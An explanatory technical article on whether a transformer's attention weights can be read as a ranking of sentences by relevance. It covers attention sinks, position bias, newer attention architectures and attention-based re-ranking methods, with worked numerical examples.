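# Whether attention weights explain how a transformer ranks sentences by relevance

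## What attention weights are and what it means to read them as a ranking

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, computes while it processes text. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1 that sets how much one position in the text draws on another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In the same paper, they remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and included examples of their own interpretations in the appendix.

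One way to read attention weights as a ranking is to give a model some sentences and a question, add up the weights that run from the question to each sentence, and treat the order of the totals as the model's own ranking by relevance. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) built a search tool on this idea in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. They assume that relevant documents receive more attention than irrelevant ones while the model processes the question, and they sort the documents by the attention each receives. Other people want to use the same totals to find out which sentences an answer came from.

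### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters of English per token for Meta's Llama 3 models. Each token occupies one position, and the model keeps a vector for each position, which is a long list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest model that paper describes). A stack of layers updates these vectors one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Since information can pass between words only through attention, it is a reasonable place to start looking for an explanation of how the model ranks sentences.

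The attention part of a layer consists of many attention heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at a position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query vector at position t and the key vector at position j determines how much t draws on j. The value vector at j is the material that then passes to t. In symbols, with d for the length of the query and key vectors, the attention weight from t to j is

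$$\alpha_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

and the head's output at position t is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

The dot product q·k is a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones would make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from, so they divide by √d. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector at t.

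A head's attention weights at each position must sum to 1, so the head cannot reduce its total attention when nothing in the text suits its function. Much of the surplus goes to an attention sink, a position (usually the first token) that receives a lot of attention whatever its meaning. The weights are also relative: a weight of 0.1 is a tenth of one head's attention at one position, and adding a strongly matching token elsewhere in the prompt would shrink it.

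Models that generate text one token at a time also have a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The code sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. *Attention backends*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used open-source model library, shows the mask for five tokens as a triangle, where the first token can draw only on itself and the fifth can draw on all five. The order of the prompt therefore matters. *HeadRank* (2026), a method for ranking passages, puts the documents before the question so that the question's tokens can place weight on them (Chen and colleagues use the same layout). If the question came first, every weight from the question to a document would be zero.

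From the second layer on, the vector at each position contains information from earlier positions as well as its own token. A printout of the weights can easily hide this, because a weight on a full stop in layer 20 applies to all the information gathered there by then, possibly including much of the sentence before it.

### Why "the model's attention" needs a rule

The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 separate attention distributions at every position. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 distributions, and the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128. The heads share some of their vectors to save memory. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) notes that the 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3-8B use only 8 sets of key and value vectors, four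 heads to a set. Each head still has its own query vectors, so the number of distributions stays at 1,024.

For a prompt of 50 tokens, the last position alone has 50 weights in each of those heads, or 51,200 in all, and the whole prompt has about 1.3 million. The model doesn't combine these weights into one score per sentence, so "the model's attention to this sentence" is defined only once someone has chosen which positions and heads to use and how to combine their weights. A read-out is a fixed rule that specifies these choices and returns one score per sentence. Published read-outs differ on all three choices.

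Methods differ in which tokens they take the attention weights from. Chen and colleagues average over all the tokens of the question, where earlier work had used only the last token. *Speculative Prefill* (2025), a method that estimates which tokens of a prompt are important, has a model generate a few more tokens and collects the weights from those, because attention from the last token alone is biased towards the first few tokens and the nearest ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the weights from the tokens of the finished answer to find out what the answer drew on. The model computes the weights from the question before it has produced any of its reply, so they measure something different from the weights from the answer.

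The choice of heads matters at least as much. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a model a report of an American football game and ask for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 puts high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the three candidate distances. One head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 put high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Chen and colleagues add up the attention weights from every head in every layer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead scores each head by how much of its attention goes to the documents that contain the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn a coefficient for each head.

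The ranking also depends on how the heads' weights are combined. *Speculative Prefill* takes the highest weight that any head in any layer gives to a token, while most read-outs take a sum or an average. Suppose one head gives sentence A 0.20 and sentence B 0.24, and a second head gives them 0.18 and 0.04. The average puts A first, at 0.19 against 0.14, but the maximum puts B first, at 0.24 against 0.20. Neither ranking is a mistake, but the model doesn't compute either one.

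### From token weights to sentence scores

Heads give weights to tokens, so a ranking of sentences needs one more step. The usual one is to sum the weights over the tokens of a sentence, which gives its attention mass, and to average over the positions the weights come from. For one head, with P for the chosen positions and s for the tokens of a sentence,

$$m(s) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{t \in P} \sum_{j \in s} \alpha_{t,j}$$

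*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* uses this formula, and so does *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), which reads its ranking directly from such masses without having the model write out a list. The formula combines a sum with a mean for the same reason that Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did in *What Does BERT Look At?*, where they converted attention between pieces of words into attention between whole words in BERT, an older transformer without a causal mask. They summed the attention going to a word's pieces and averaged the attention coming from them, because the shares leaving each word then still sum to 1.

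This example and its numbers are invented. A prompt contains a start token, four sentences and a question asking what year the old bridge closed. Each word and each punctuation mark counts as one token. One head, at the last token of the question, distributes its attention as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Attention mass | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
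| S1 "The town council met on Monday." | 7 | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| S2 "The old bridge was closed in 1987 after a flood." | 11 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| S3 "The closure of the old bridge in 1987 cut the mill off from the road." | 16 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| S4 "A new bridge opened nearby." | 6 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| The question | 9 | 0.15 | 0.017 |

A naive reading ranks S1 first, even though it is about a council meeting and has nothing to do with the bridge. S2 and S3, which both contain the year, come second and third. The four sentences together receive only 0.35 of the head's attention, because half goes to the start token and 0.15 to the question itself. Rescaling the sentence scores to sum to 1 would give S1 0.37 and S2 0.31. These scores look more decisive, but the order is the same and they no longer show the start token's share.

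Dividing by length does not fix the ranking. S1 still has the highest mean attention weight, and S3 drops from third place to last, behind a sentence about a different bridge.

The sum favours long sentences because they have more tokens to receive attention. A head that spread its weight evenly over the 50 tokens of this prompt, regardless of content, would give S3 a mass of 0.32 and S4 a mass of 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that their read-out, which also sums over tokens, avoids this length bias because the weights from each question token sum to 1. But that constraint fixes only the total that all the documents receive together, and if the weight is spread evenly, each document's share is still proportional to its length.

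Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, studied recommender systems in which a language model gets the titles of products a customer has already chosen and generates the title of the next one. They found that the total weight on an earlier product's tokens rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens. To correct for this, they subtract the logarithm of the total weight expected for an item of that length from each token's score before the softmax. The slope may differ for sentences in a document, but the mechanism is general. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) describes Chen and colleagues' calibration step, which subtracts the attention a document gets under an empty question, as a way to reduce bias from document length, which implies that the uncorrected sum has such a bias.

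The mean per token can instead penalise longer sentences. If a head puts all its attention for a sentence on the one token that matters, such as "1987", every further word in that sentence lowers its score. S3 gives more detail than S2 about the effects of the closure, and the mean penalises it for the extra words. The sum is the natural measure of how much of a head's output weighting goes to a sentence, while the mean measures how concentrated that attention is. When sentences differ greatly in length, a ranking that holds under only one of these measures is weak evidence.

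### Relevance, contribution, influence, explanation and self-report

Even the best method of scoring sentences by attention weights measures only how much attention each sentence receives. People who read these scores as a ranking usually want them to measure something else, which could be any of several things.

Relevance is how much a sentence helps answer the question, according to human judgment or a dataset's labels. S2 and S3 are relevant to the year of the closure and S1 is not, regardless of what any attention head computes.

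A sentence's contribution is how much of a head's output vector comes from that sentence. It depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, so if the value vectors for S1 are very short, its weight of 0.13 adds almost nothing to the output.

A sentence's influence is how much removing it changes the probability of the model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this notion and distinguish it from support, which is whether a source backs up the answer. The distinction matters in the bridge example, where S2 and S3 both support "1987", yet removing either may barely change that answer's probability as long as the other remains.

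An explanation is an account of why the model produced its answer or ranking. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the output depended on, and plausible if it looks sensible to people. For example, "The model took the year from S2" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model took the year from S3.

A self-report is the model's statement, in words or numbers, about its own internal processing, such as "I concentrated on S2." The statement is also generated text, and whether it matches the attention weights has to be measured.

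Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to another. If attention mass ranks documents in nearly the same order as human judges do, it is a good search tool, but this does not show that the model's answer depended on the top-ranked document.

### Who can read the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its attention weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define such a model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer, a description of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Extracting the attention weights is easy for short texts. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the company's library returns them only on request, as one array per layer with an entry for every head and every pair of positions.

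Storing the weights is harder for long texts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. At two bytes per weight, full arrays for the 50-token bridge prompt in a model with 1,024 heads take about 5 megabytes. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, they would take about 20 terabytes. Fast attention code avoids this problem by never storing the weights. FlashAttention, the best-known version, goes through the key vectors in blocks, keeps a running maximum and a running sum of the exponentiated scores, and adds each block's share to the output (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026, *OrigaMI*). The exact weight of any token depends on the sum over all the blocks, and by the time that sum is complete, the code has discarded the earlier scores, although the output is still exact. Code of this type is the default in vLLM and SGLang, two engines that companies use to serve models to many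 users, so even an operator with full access to a model normally has no record of its attention.

This is an engineering obstacle, and there are ways around it. A researcher can switch to the basic implementation, which is slower but stores the whole array. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute only the weights they need from the model's saved vectors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their whole attribution step, including the recomputation, takes less than half the time of a single pass through the model. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to export the weights above a chosen threshold while it runs.

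Users of a closed model can't see its attention weights, because they can only send text and get text back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access, with no view of weights, activations or intermediate computations, and describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations. Chen and colleagues point out that their method would work on proprietary models if the vendors chose to implement it. Users could also run the same prompt through an open-weight model, but they would see that model's attention rather than the closed model's.

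A user of a closed model can only ask it for its attention weights, and it may well return a neat list of sentences with a number beside each. Michaelov and colleagues discuss a close parallel, in which a user asks a closed model for the probabilities of its second and third most likely diagnoses. They warn that nothing guarantees a relationship between the figures in the reply and the probabilities the model actually assigned. A list of attention weights is likewise a self-report, and the user has no access to the real weights to check it against.

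## Where raw attention points in a context

The most direct way to look for a relevance ranking is to pool the attention weights of every head and see which sentence receives the most weight. *Which Sentence Receives the Most Attention?*, a post on a George Washington University blog, describes a small test of this kind. Its author had noticed that when a prompt warned about the cost of medical tests, GPT recommended the same tests as before and only added a sentence about not ordering too many. Perhaps the recommendations drew on the list of symptoms, and only the added sentence drew on the warning. GPT-4 is a closed model, so the author used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, an older open-weight model from Meta.

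The prompt asked for fun facts about the Holy Roman Empire, nuclear fusion and the TV show *Friends*, in that order. If attention tracked relevance, it would move from the first request to the third as the answer went on. Instead, the start token dominated the attention map, even after the author grouped the tokens into sentences. Removing the special tokens lowered the top of the colour scale from 0.09 to 0.025. The first sentence of the reply still stood out, but the author could not tell whether the most relevant request received any extra attention.

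The post covers only one prompt and one model, and it doesn't specify how heads, layers or tokens are combined, which affects how small the differences really are. The total for a sentence with a dominant start token would be far above 0.09, so the figures are probably means per token. A mean of 0.025 over a 12-token sentence would give an attention mass of 0.30, which is not negligible. The lack of any visible pattern is harder to dismiss. Attention sinks and position bias are two likely causes, and better measurements of both exist.

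### Attention sinks

The start token's dominance in LLaMA 2 is normal. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term, averaged over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens and found that the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first, in every layer except the bottom two. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, about 92% of the heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 have one, and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama, almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt goes to the start token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

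The softmax is a large part of the reason. Suppose a head fetches dates, and the text so far contains none. Every token gets a low score, but the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If 50 tokens all score 0, or all score −10, each gets a weight of 0.02. The head then outputs an average of 50 unrelated value vectors, which the layer adds as noise to the vector at the current position.

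A sink avoids this. In an invented example, the first token scores 6 and the other 49 still score 0. The first token gets 0.89 of the weight, and because its value vector is usually short, the head adds very little. If one of the other tokens is a date and scores 8, it gets 0.87 and the first token drops to 0.12. Barbero and colleagues examine a real head that works like this, in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. They compare its behavior to an "if-else" statement: if the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start token.

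Experiments support this account. Gu and colleagues trained language models of about 60 million parameters and found sinks in 18% of the heads. The figure fell to 0.4% when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately and doesn't constrain the sum of the weights. It rose to 30% when they kept the sigmoid but made the weights sum to 1. At 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid cut the figure from 45% to 2.5% and made predictions only slightly worse. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for a task in which a model should act only at a trigger token. A softmax model that does this task well must have a strong sink at all other positions, but a model with ReLU attention can do it without one because its weights can all be zero.

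The training objective also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) trained tiny models of about 1 million parameters to retrieve a value from filler text. The first token received 31.6% of attention on average when the training loss covered every position, and 4.9% when it covered only the answer. One would expect this if sinks come from heads that must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing to fetch. But the share ranged from 9% to 46% across the three runs with the full loss, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

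One account of why the sink is usually the first token starts from the causal mask, which lets every later position attend to that token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention never updates the first token's vector, because it has nothing earlier to draw on. Its key vector therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and a model can learn to use it as a fixed default. Gu and colleagues found that this key vector is short but points in nearly the same direction as most query vectors, so the match is still strong.

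The meaning of the token that acts as the attention sink seems to matter little. Gu and colleagues put a random token at the start of every training text, and the sink stayed on the first token and became more common. When they instead always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. When they gave each head an extra learned key vector with an all-zero value vector, the sink moved from the text to that key.

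Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks limit how much a model mixes information between positions. Each attention layer does some of this mixing, and in a deep model with a long context, repeated mixing can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. Attention to the start token mixes in almost nothing, so it slows this down. To test the idea, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start token. This fits with the first account: the softmax creates the need for a default, the mask makes the first token a convenient one, and training keeps it because it limits mixing.

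Deleting the start token from the results doesn't undo its effect on a ranking. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention there still spreads 0.1 over the rest of the prompt, perhaps in no meaningful pattern. The average combines these small weights from hundreds of such heads with the weights from the few heads that attend to relevant text. Sinks can also form inside sentences. Gu and colleagues cite earlier reports of them on full stops and line breaks, at positions that vary between models. If a full stop acts as a sink, its sentence gets a high attention mass because of its punctuation.

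### Position bias

Attention also depends on where a passage is in the prompt, well beyond the first token. Measuring this cleanly requires passages that should all receive the same attention. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct ten examples of a numerical prediction task, each with ten input variables and a result, and asked for the result of a new case. They generated all the data from one linear formula with a little noise, so an example's position in the list did not affect its usefulness.

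The researchers summed the weights from the tokens of the predicted number to the tokens of each example and averaged over heads. The first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle, forming a U-shaped pattern. Within the examples, the first and last variables likewise received more attention than the others. A statistical test rejected an even distribution in each case (p < 0.001). The pattern also appeared with twenty different examples. When they shuffled the variables, the ones that landed at the ends received the extra attention.

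The predictions also depended on the order of the ten examples, and reversing it changed the model's average error by about 10%. Liu and colleagues suggest the uneven attention as a plausible explanation but did not test this by changing the attention, so the two may only be correlated.

A sentence may therefore rank high only because of where it appears in the prompt. In the invented bridge example, S1 has the highest attention mass and also comes directly after the start token. Reordering the sentences is an easy way to check whether the ranking follows their content or their positions. Calibrating with an empty question can reduce the positional bias.

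### What the averages can still show

Raw averages do carry some information. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, studied prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models often say no when X is false. They used 500 true and 500 false statements and ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

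For each false claim, they added up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the two occurrences of the claim, and averaged over all heads and layers. They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong, where "wrong" means it failed to confirm the user's stated belief.

| Model | Share on claim, right answers | Share on claim, wrong answers | Increase | Wrong answers |
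|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | +86% | 292 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.015 | 0.024 | +65% | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.035 | 0.057 | +61% | 85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.013 | 0.021 | +60% | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 0.016 | +50% | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | +39% | 202 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.013 | 0.018 | +34% | 103 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.054 | 0.071 | +32% | 289 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.085 | 0.098 | +14% | 341 |
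| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | +1% | 318 |

The share was higher for wrong answers in every model, and the difference was significant in all but Llama 3.2 3B. These nine differences remained significant in a regression that controlled for the claim's length.

Nguyen and Salim argue that the models get these questions wrong because they check whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of 9,000 written chains of reasoning, the models answered correctly on 25% of false claims when they checked the facts and 76% when they didn't. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief. Extra attention to the claim is consistent with this explanation.

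To test whether the attention causes the errors, they reduced it while the model wrote its answer. They added a negative number to the claim tokens' scores before the softmax. Adding −2, for instance, multiplies a token's weight by about 0.14 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Reducing the attention raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 73.9% to 82.4% over true and false claims together, while its accuracy on a control task, judging whether the claim was true, fell by only a percentage point. In Qwen 3.5 9B the gain was within the margin of error. Of the other eight models, Llama 3.2 3B got worse and the rest showed little or no benefit. So the difference in attention is widespread, but the evidence that it affects the answer is good for only one of the ten models.

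This study succeeded where the LLaMA 2 test failed partly because it made an easier comparison. It compared attention to the same part of the prompt across many questions, so sinks and position bias affected both groups similarly. Ranking sentences requires comparing different parts of one prompt, where these biases differ from sentence to sentence. The study also doesn't support treating high average attention as a sign of relevance, because the models attended more to the claim when they were answering a different question from the one the user asked.

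### Newer architectures

The Llama models above use ordinary softmax attention in every layer. Many models from 2025 and 2026 do not, so the attention weights available to inspect are different.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position:

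$$o'_t = \sigma(W x_t) \odot o_t$$

Here x is the vector entering the layer, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When a head has no useful information to retrieve, its gate can now go near zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The share was still 30% when all heads used the same gate, and 45% when the gate could not go below 0.5. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and related models use this mechanism.

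With weaker sinks, more of the weight falls on the sentences, but the weights alone don't include the gate's effect. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gate acts after the softmax and controls how strongly each head contributes. If two heads each give S2 a weight of 0.4, an average of the weights counts them equally, even if one head's gate is at 0.9 and the other's is at 0.05. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the mean gate value was 0.116, so the gate heavily reduced most heads' outputs most of the time.

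Weaker sinks do not necessarily remove position bias either. In the tiny models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, sink size and the effect of position on recall varied independently. This is weak evidence, because two of their four architectures never learned the task and their gates stayed mostly open.

Another solution is to let the weights sum to less than 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the developer DeepSeek, adds a learned term to the denominator of each head's softmax. This term takes a share of the attention but belongs to no token, so a head's weights on the text can sum to almost 0. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by a sigmoid gate that approaches 1 when the scores are high. The weights therefore show when a head is inactive, unless they are rescaled to sum to 1.

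Linear attention is a bigger change, because it has no softmax weights at all. Each head keeps a matrix of fixed size, its state, and updates it at every token. In Gated DeltaNet, a common version, the update is

$$e_t = v_t - a_t S_{t-1} k_t, \qquad S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, e_t k_t^{\top}$$

which rearranges the equations in *SWGDN* (2026). The old state first fades by the factor a. The head then looks up what the state holds for the new key vector, compares it with the new value vector, and writes in a fraction β of the difference e. The output is the state multiplied by the query vector. One can work out a coefficient for each earlier token from these equations, but the coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not shares of attention.

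Models usually combine linear and full attention layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that only 25% of the layers in Qwen3.5 use full attention, which is gated. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three linear layers for each full one, and Rizwan and colleagues count 69 linear layers out of 93 in Kimi K3. In the false-claim study, an average over the layers of a Qwen 3.5 model can therefore include only the quarter that have attention weights. The claims also received a much larger share of attention in the Qwen models (0.035 to 0.098) than in the others (0.011 to 0.024), perhaps because the Qwen models' gates leave more attention for the text. Averages from models with different architectures are not on the same scale.

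Sparse attention comes closest to giving a model a ranking of its own. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\operatorname{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The sum runs over a few small heads, each with its own query vector and weight w, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all other tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

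DeepSeek trains the indexer to imitate the main attention. In a warm-up stage, it keeps full attention and trains only the indexer. It sums the attention weights over all heads, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and uses as the loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between these totals and the softmax of the indexer's scores. After 1,000 steps, DeepSeek turns on the selection and trains the whole model for another 15,000 steps, during which the indexer is still trained to match the main attention on the selected tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar method, also with a warm-up under full attention.

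These models compute one score per token, and the scores determine which tokens the main attention can use. But the indexer is trained to match attention summed over all heads, which sinks and position bias distort, and its loss has no term for relevance. The selection also has no effect on short prompts such as the 50-token bridge example, where every token would be among the top 2,048.

DeepSeek-V4 makes sentence scores harder to define. It compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry before scoring, and its main attention covers these entries and a window of recent tokens. When a group includes the end of one sentence and the beginning of the next, the weight on its entry doesn't belong to either sentence alone.

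## Reading a relevance ranking from selected attention heads

Search engines often use a fast program to collect a few dozen or a few hundred candidate passages, then a slower model, called a re-ranker, to put them in a better order. The fast program is often BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Re-ranking datasets include labels that mark the relevant passages, so they are useful for testing whether attention weights follow relevance after a correction for sinks and position bias. The corrected weights do follow relevance to some extent, and the best results come from using only a small fraction of the model's heads.

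### In-context re-ranking

Chen and colleagues call their method, which adds up the attention from the question to each passage over all heads and layers, in-context re-ranking (ICR). It uses an ordinary language model without further training. The calibration step repeats the measurement with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracts the result. With $a_j(x)$ for the total attention that token j gets from the text x, averaged over the tokens of x, a passage d scores

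$$s(d) = \sum_{j \in d} \big( a_j(\text{question}) - a_j(\text{N/A}) \big)$$

The sum leaves out tokens whose difference is more than two standard deviations below the passage's average. The subtraction is meant to correct for bias. "N/A" doesn't ask for anything, so an unbiased re-ranker would give every passage the same score. Any differences must come from something other than the question, such as position or punctuation. The software can reuse the passages' key and value vectors from the first run, which keeps the overhead of calibration to about 30%, according to Chen and colleagues.

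In the invented bridge example, suppose the head distributes its attention under "N/A" as in the third column.

| Sentence | Mass, real question | Mass, "N/A" | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (council meeting) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| S2 (closed in 1987 after a flood) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| S3 (closure cut off the mill) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| S4 (new bridge nearby) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

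S1 drops from first place to a tie for last because it gets the same attention whether or not the query is about the bridge. The two sentences with the year now rank highest. Dividing by length no longer changes the order, with S2 scoring 0.0064 per token and S3 scoring 0.0025. However, the calibrated score measures a change in attention, so if a sentence answers the question but already gets a lot of attention under "N/A", its score reflects only the increase.

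Most studies in this area report nDCG@10, a measure that Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed in 2002. It compares the first ten places of a ranking with the best possible order:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the best order}}$$

Here r is the label of the item in place i, for example 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. A relevant item adds 1 to the DCG in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. In the bridge example, S2 and S3 are relevant, so the best order has a DCG of 1.63. The raw ranking puts them second and third, so its DCG is 1.13 and its nDCG is 0.69. The calibrated ranking has an nDCG of 1. Papers usually multiply nDCG by 100.

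Chen and colleagues found a U-shaped position bias in the "N/A" scores of both Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Within passages, Llama also favoured titles, names and punctuation. Llama's nDCG@10, averaged over one dataset of scientific claims and one of financial questions, was 57.1 with the full method and 50.0 without calibration. Taking the weights from only the last token of the question lowered the full method's score to 46.3, so using all the question's tokens mattered more than calibration. Without either, the score was 40.5.

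Calibration also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the bias toward long passages. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* tested this on over 4,000 cases from BEIR, a collection of search datasets. In each case, the relevant passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With all of Llama's heads and no calibration, the short relevant passage ranked above the long irrelevant one only 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to 59%.

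### Choosing heads by their attention to relevant passages

ICR adds up all the heads, including many that have nothing to do with finding relevant text. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues had searched for retrieval heads by looking for copying: while the model writes a word of the answer, a retrieval head puts its highest weight on the same word in the source. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* argues that this misses heads that find relevant text without copying it. Its method, QRHead, scores each head by the attention mass that passes from the question to the passages labelled relevant, averaged over a small set of examples T:

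$$\text{QR}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(q,\,D^*) \in T}\; \sum_{d \in D^*} m_h(d)$$

D* contains the relevant passages for question q, and m is the attention mass for head h. Seventy questions about chat histories were enough to find useful heads. The method ranks new passages by averaging the calibrated masses of the top 16 heads, or the top 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers then tested whether the model needs these heads by masking them in the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. When they masked the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of its heads, the model failed almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, and only 8 heads were on both lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was clear with 16 masked heads but smaller with 32.

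This is stronger evidence than a match between attention and labels, because it shows that the model relies on the heads to find a sentence. But finding one sentence in irrelevant text is easier than ranking many partly relevant ones. The researchers also say they don't fully understand why these heads work. Studies of the circuits that compute relevance address that question more directly.

They compared four sets of heads on BEIR, with the passages in random order:

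| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B, nDCG@10 | Qwen2.5-7B, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 22.6 |
| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| 16 QRHeads | 47.5 | 31.9 |

Even 16 random heads carry some information about relevance in Llama, but the selected heads do far better. Most of the gain over the copying heads comes from the new scoring rule. When the researchers applied it to the artificial needle tests that Wu and colleagues used, Llama scored 46.8. Using real questions to choose the heads raised the score by only 0.7.

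The random order also affected the scores. With the passages in BM25's order, the all-heads score was 48.5 in Llama and 42.8 in Qwen. A large part of Qwen's apparent ability to rank passages therefore came from their positions, even after calibration, because BM25 had already put good passages in places that attract attention. The QRHeads lost less from shuffling, but their score in Qwen still fell from 44.2 to 31.9.

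### Choosing heads by contrast

A head that gives a lot of attention to the relevant passage may give just as much to a misleading one. In an invented example, head A gives the relevant passage 0.30 and a distractor 0.35, while head B gives them 0.10 and 0.01. QRHead prefers A because 0.30 is larger than 0.10, but only B puts the relevant passage first. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* therefore introduces a score, CoRe, that compares the relevant passage with the distractors:

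$$\text{CoRe}(h) = \frac{\exp(m_h(d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(m_h(d^+)/\tau) + \sum_{d^-} \exp(m_h(d^-)/\tau)}$$

Here d⁺ is the relevant passage, each d⁻ is a distractor, and τ controls how sensitive the score is to differences. With τ = 0.1, head A scores 0.38 and head B scores 0.71. The researchers averaged this score over 1,000 questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 distractors that a search program had rated as similar to the question. They kept the eight best heads in each model.

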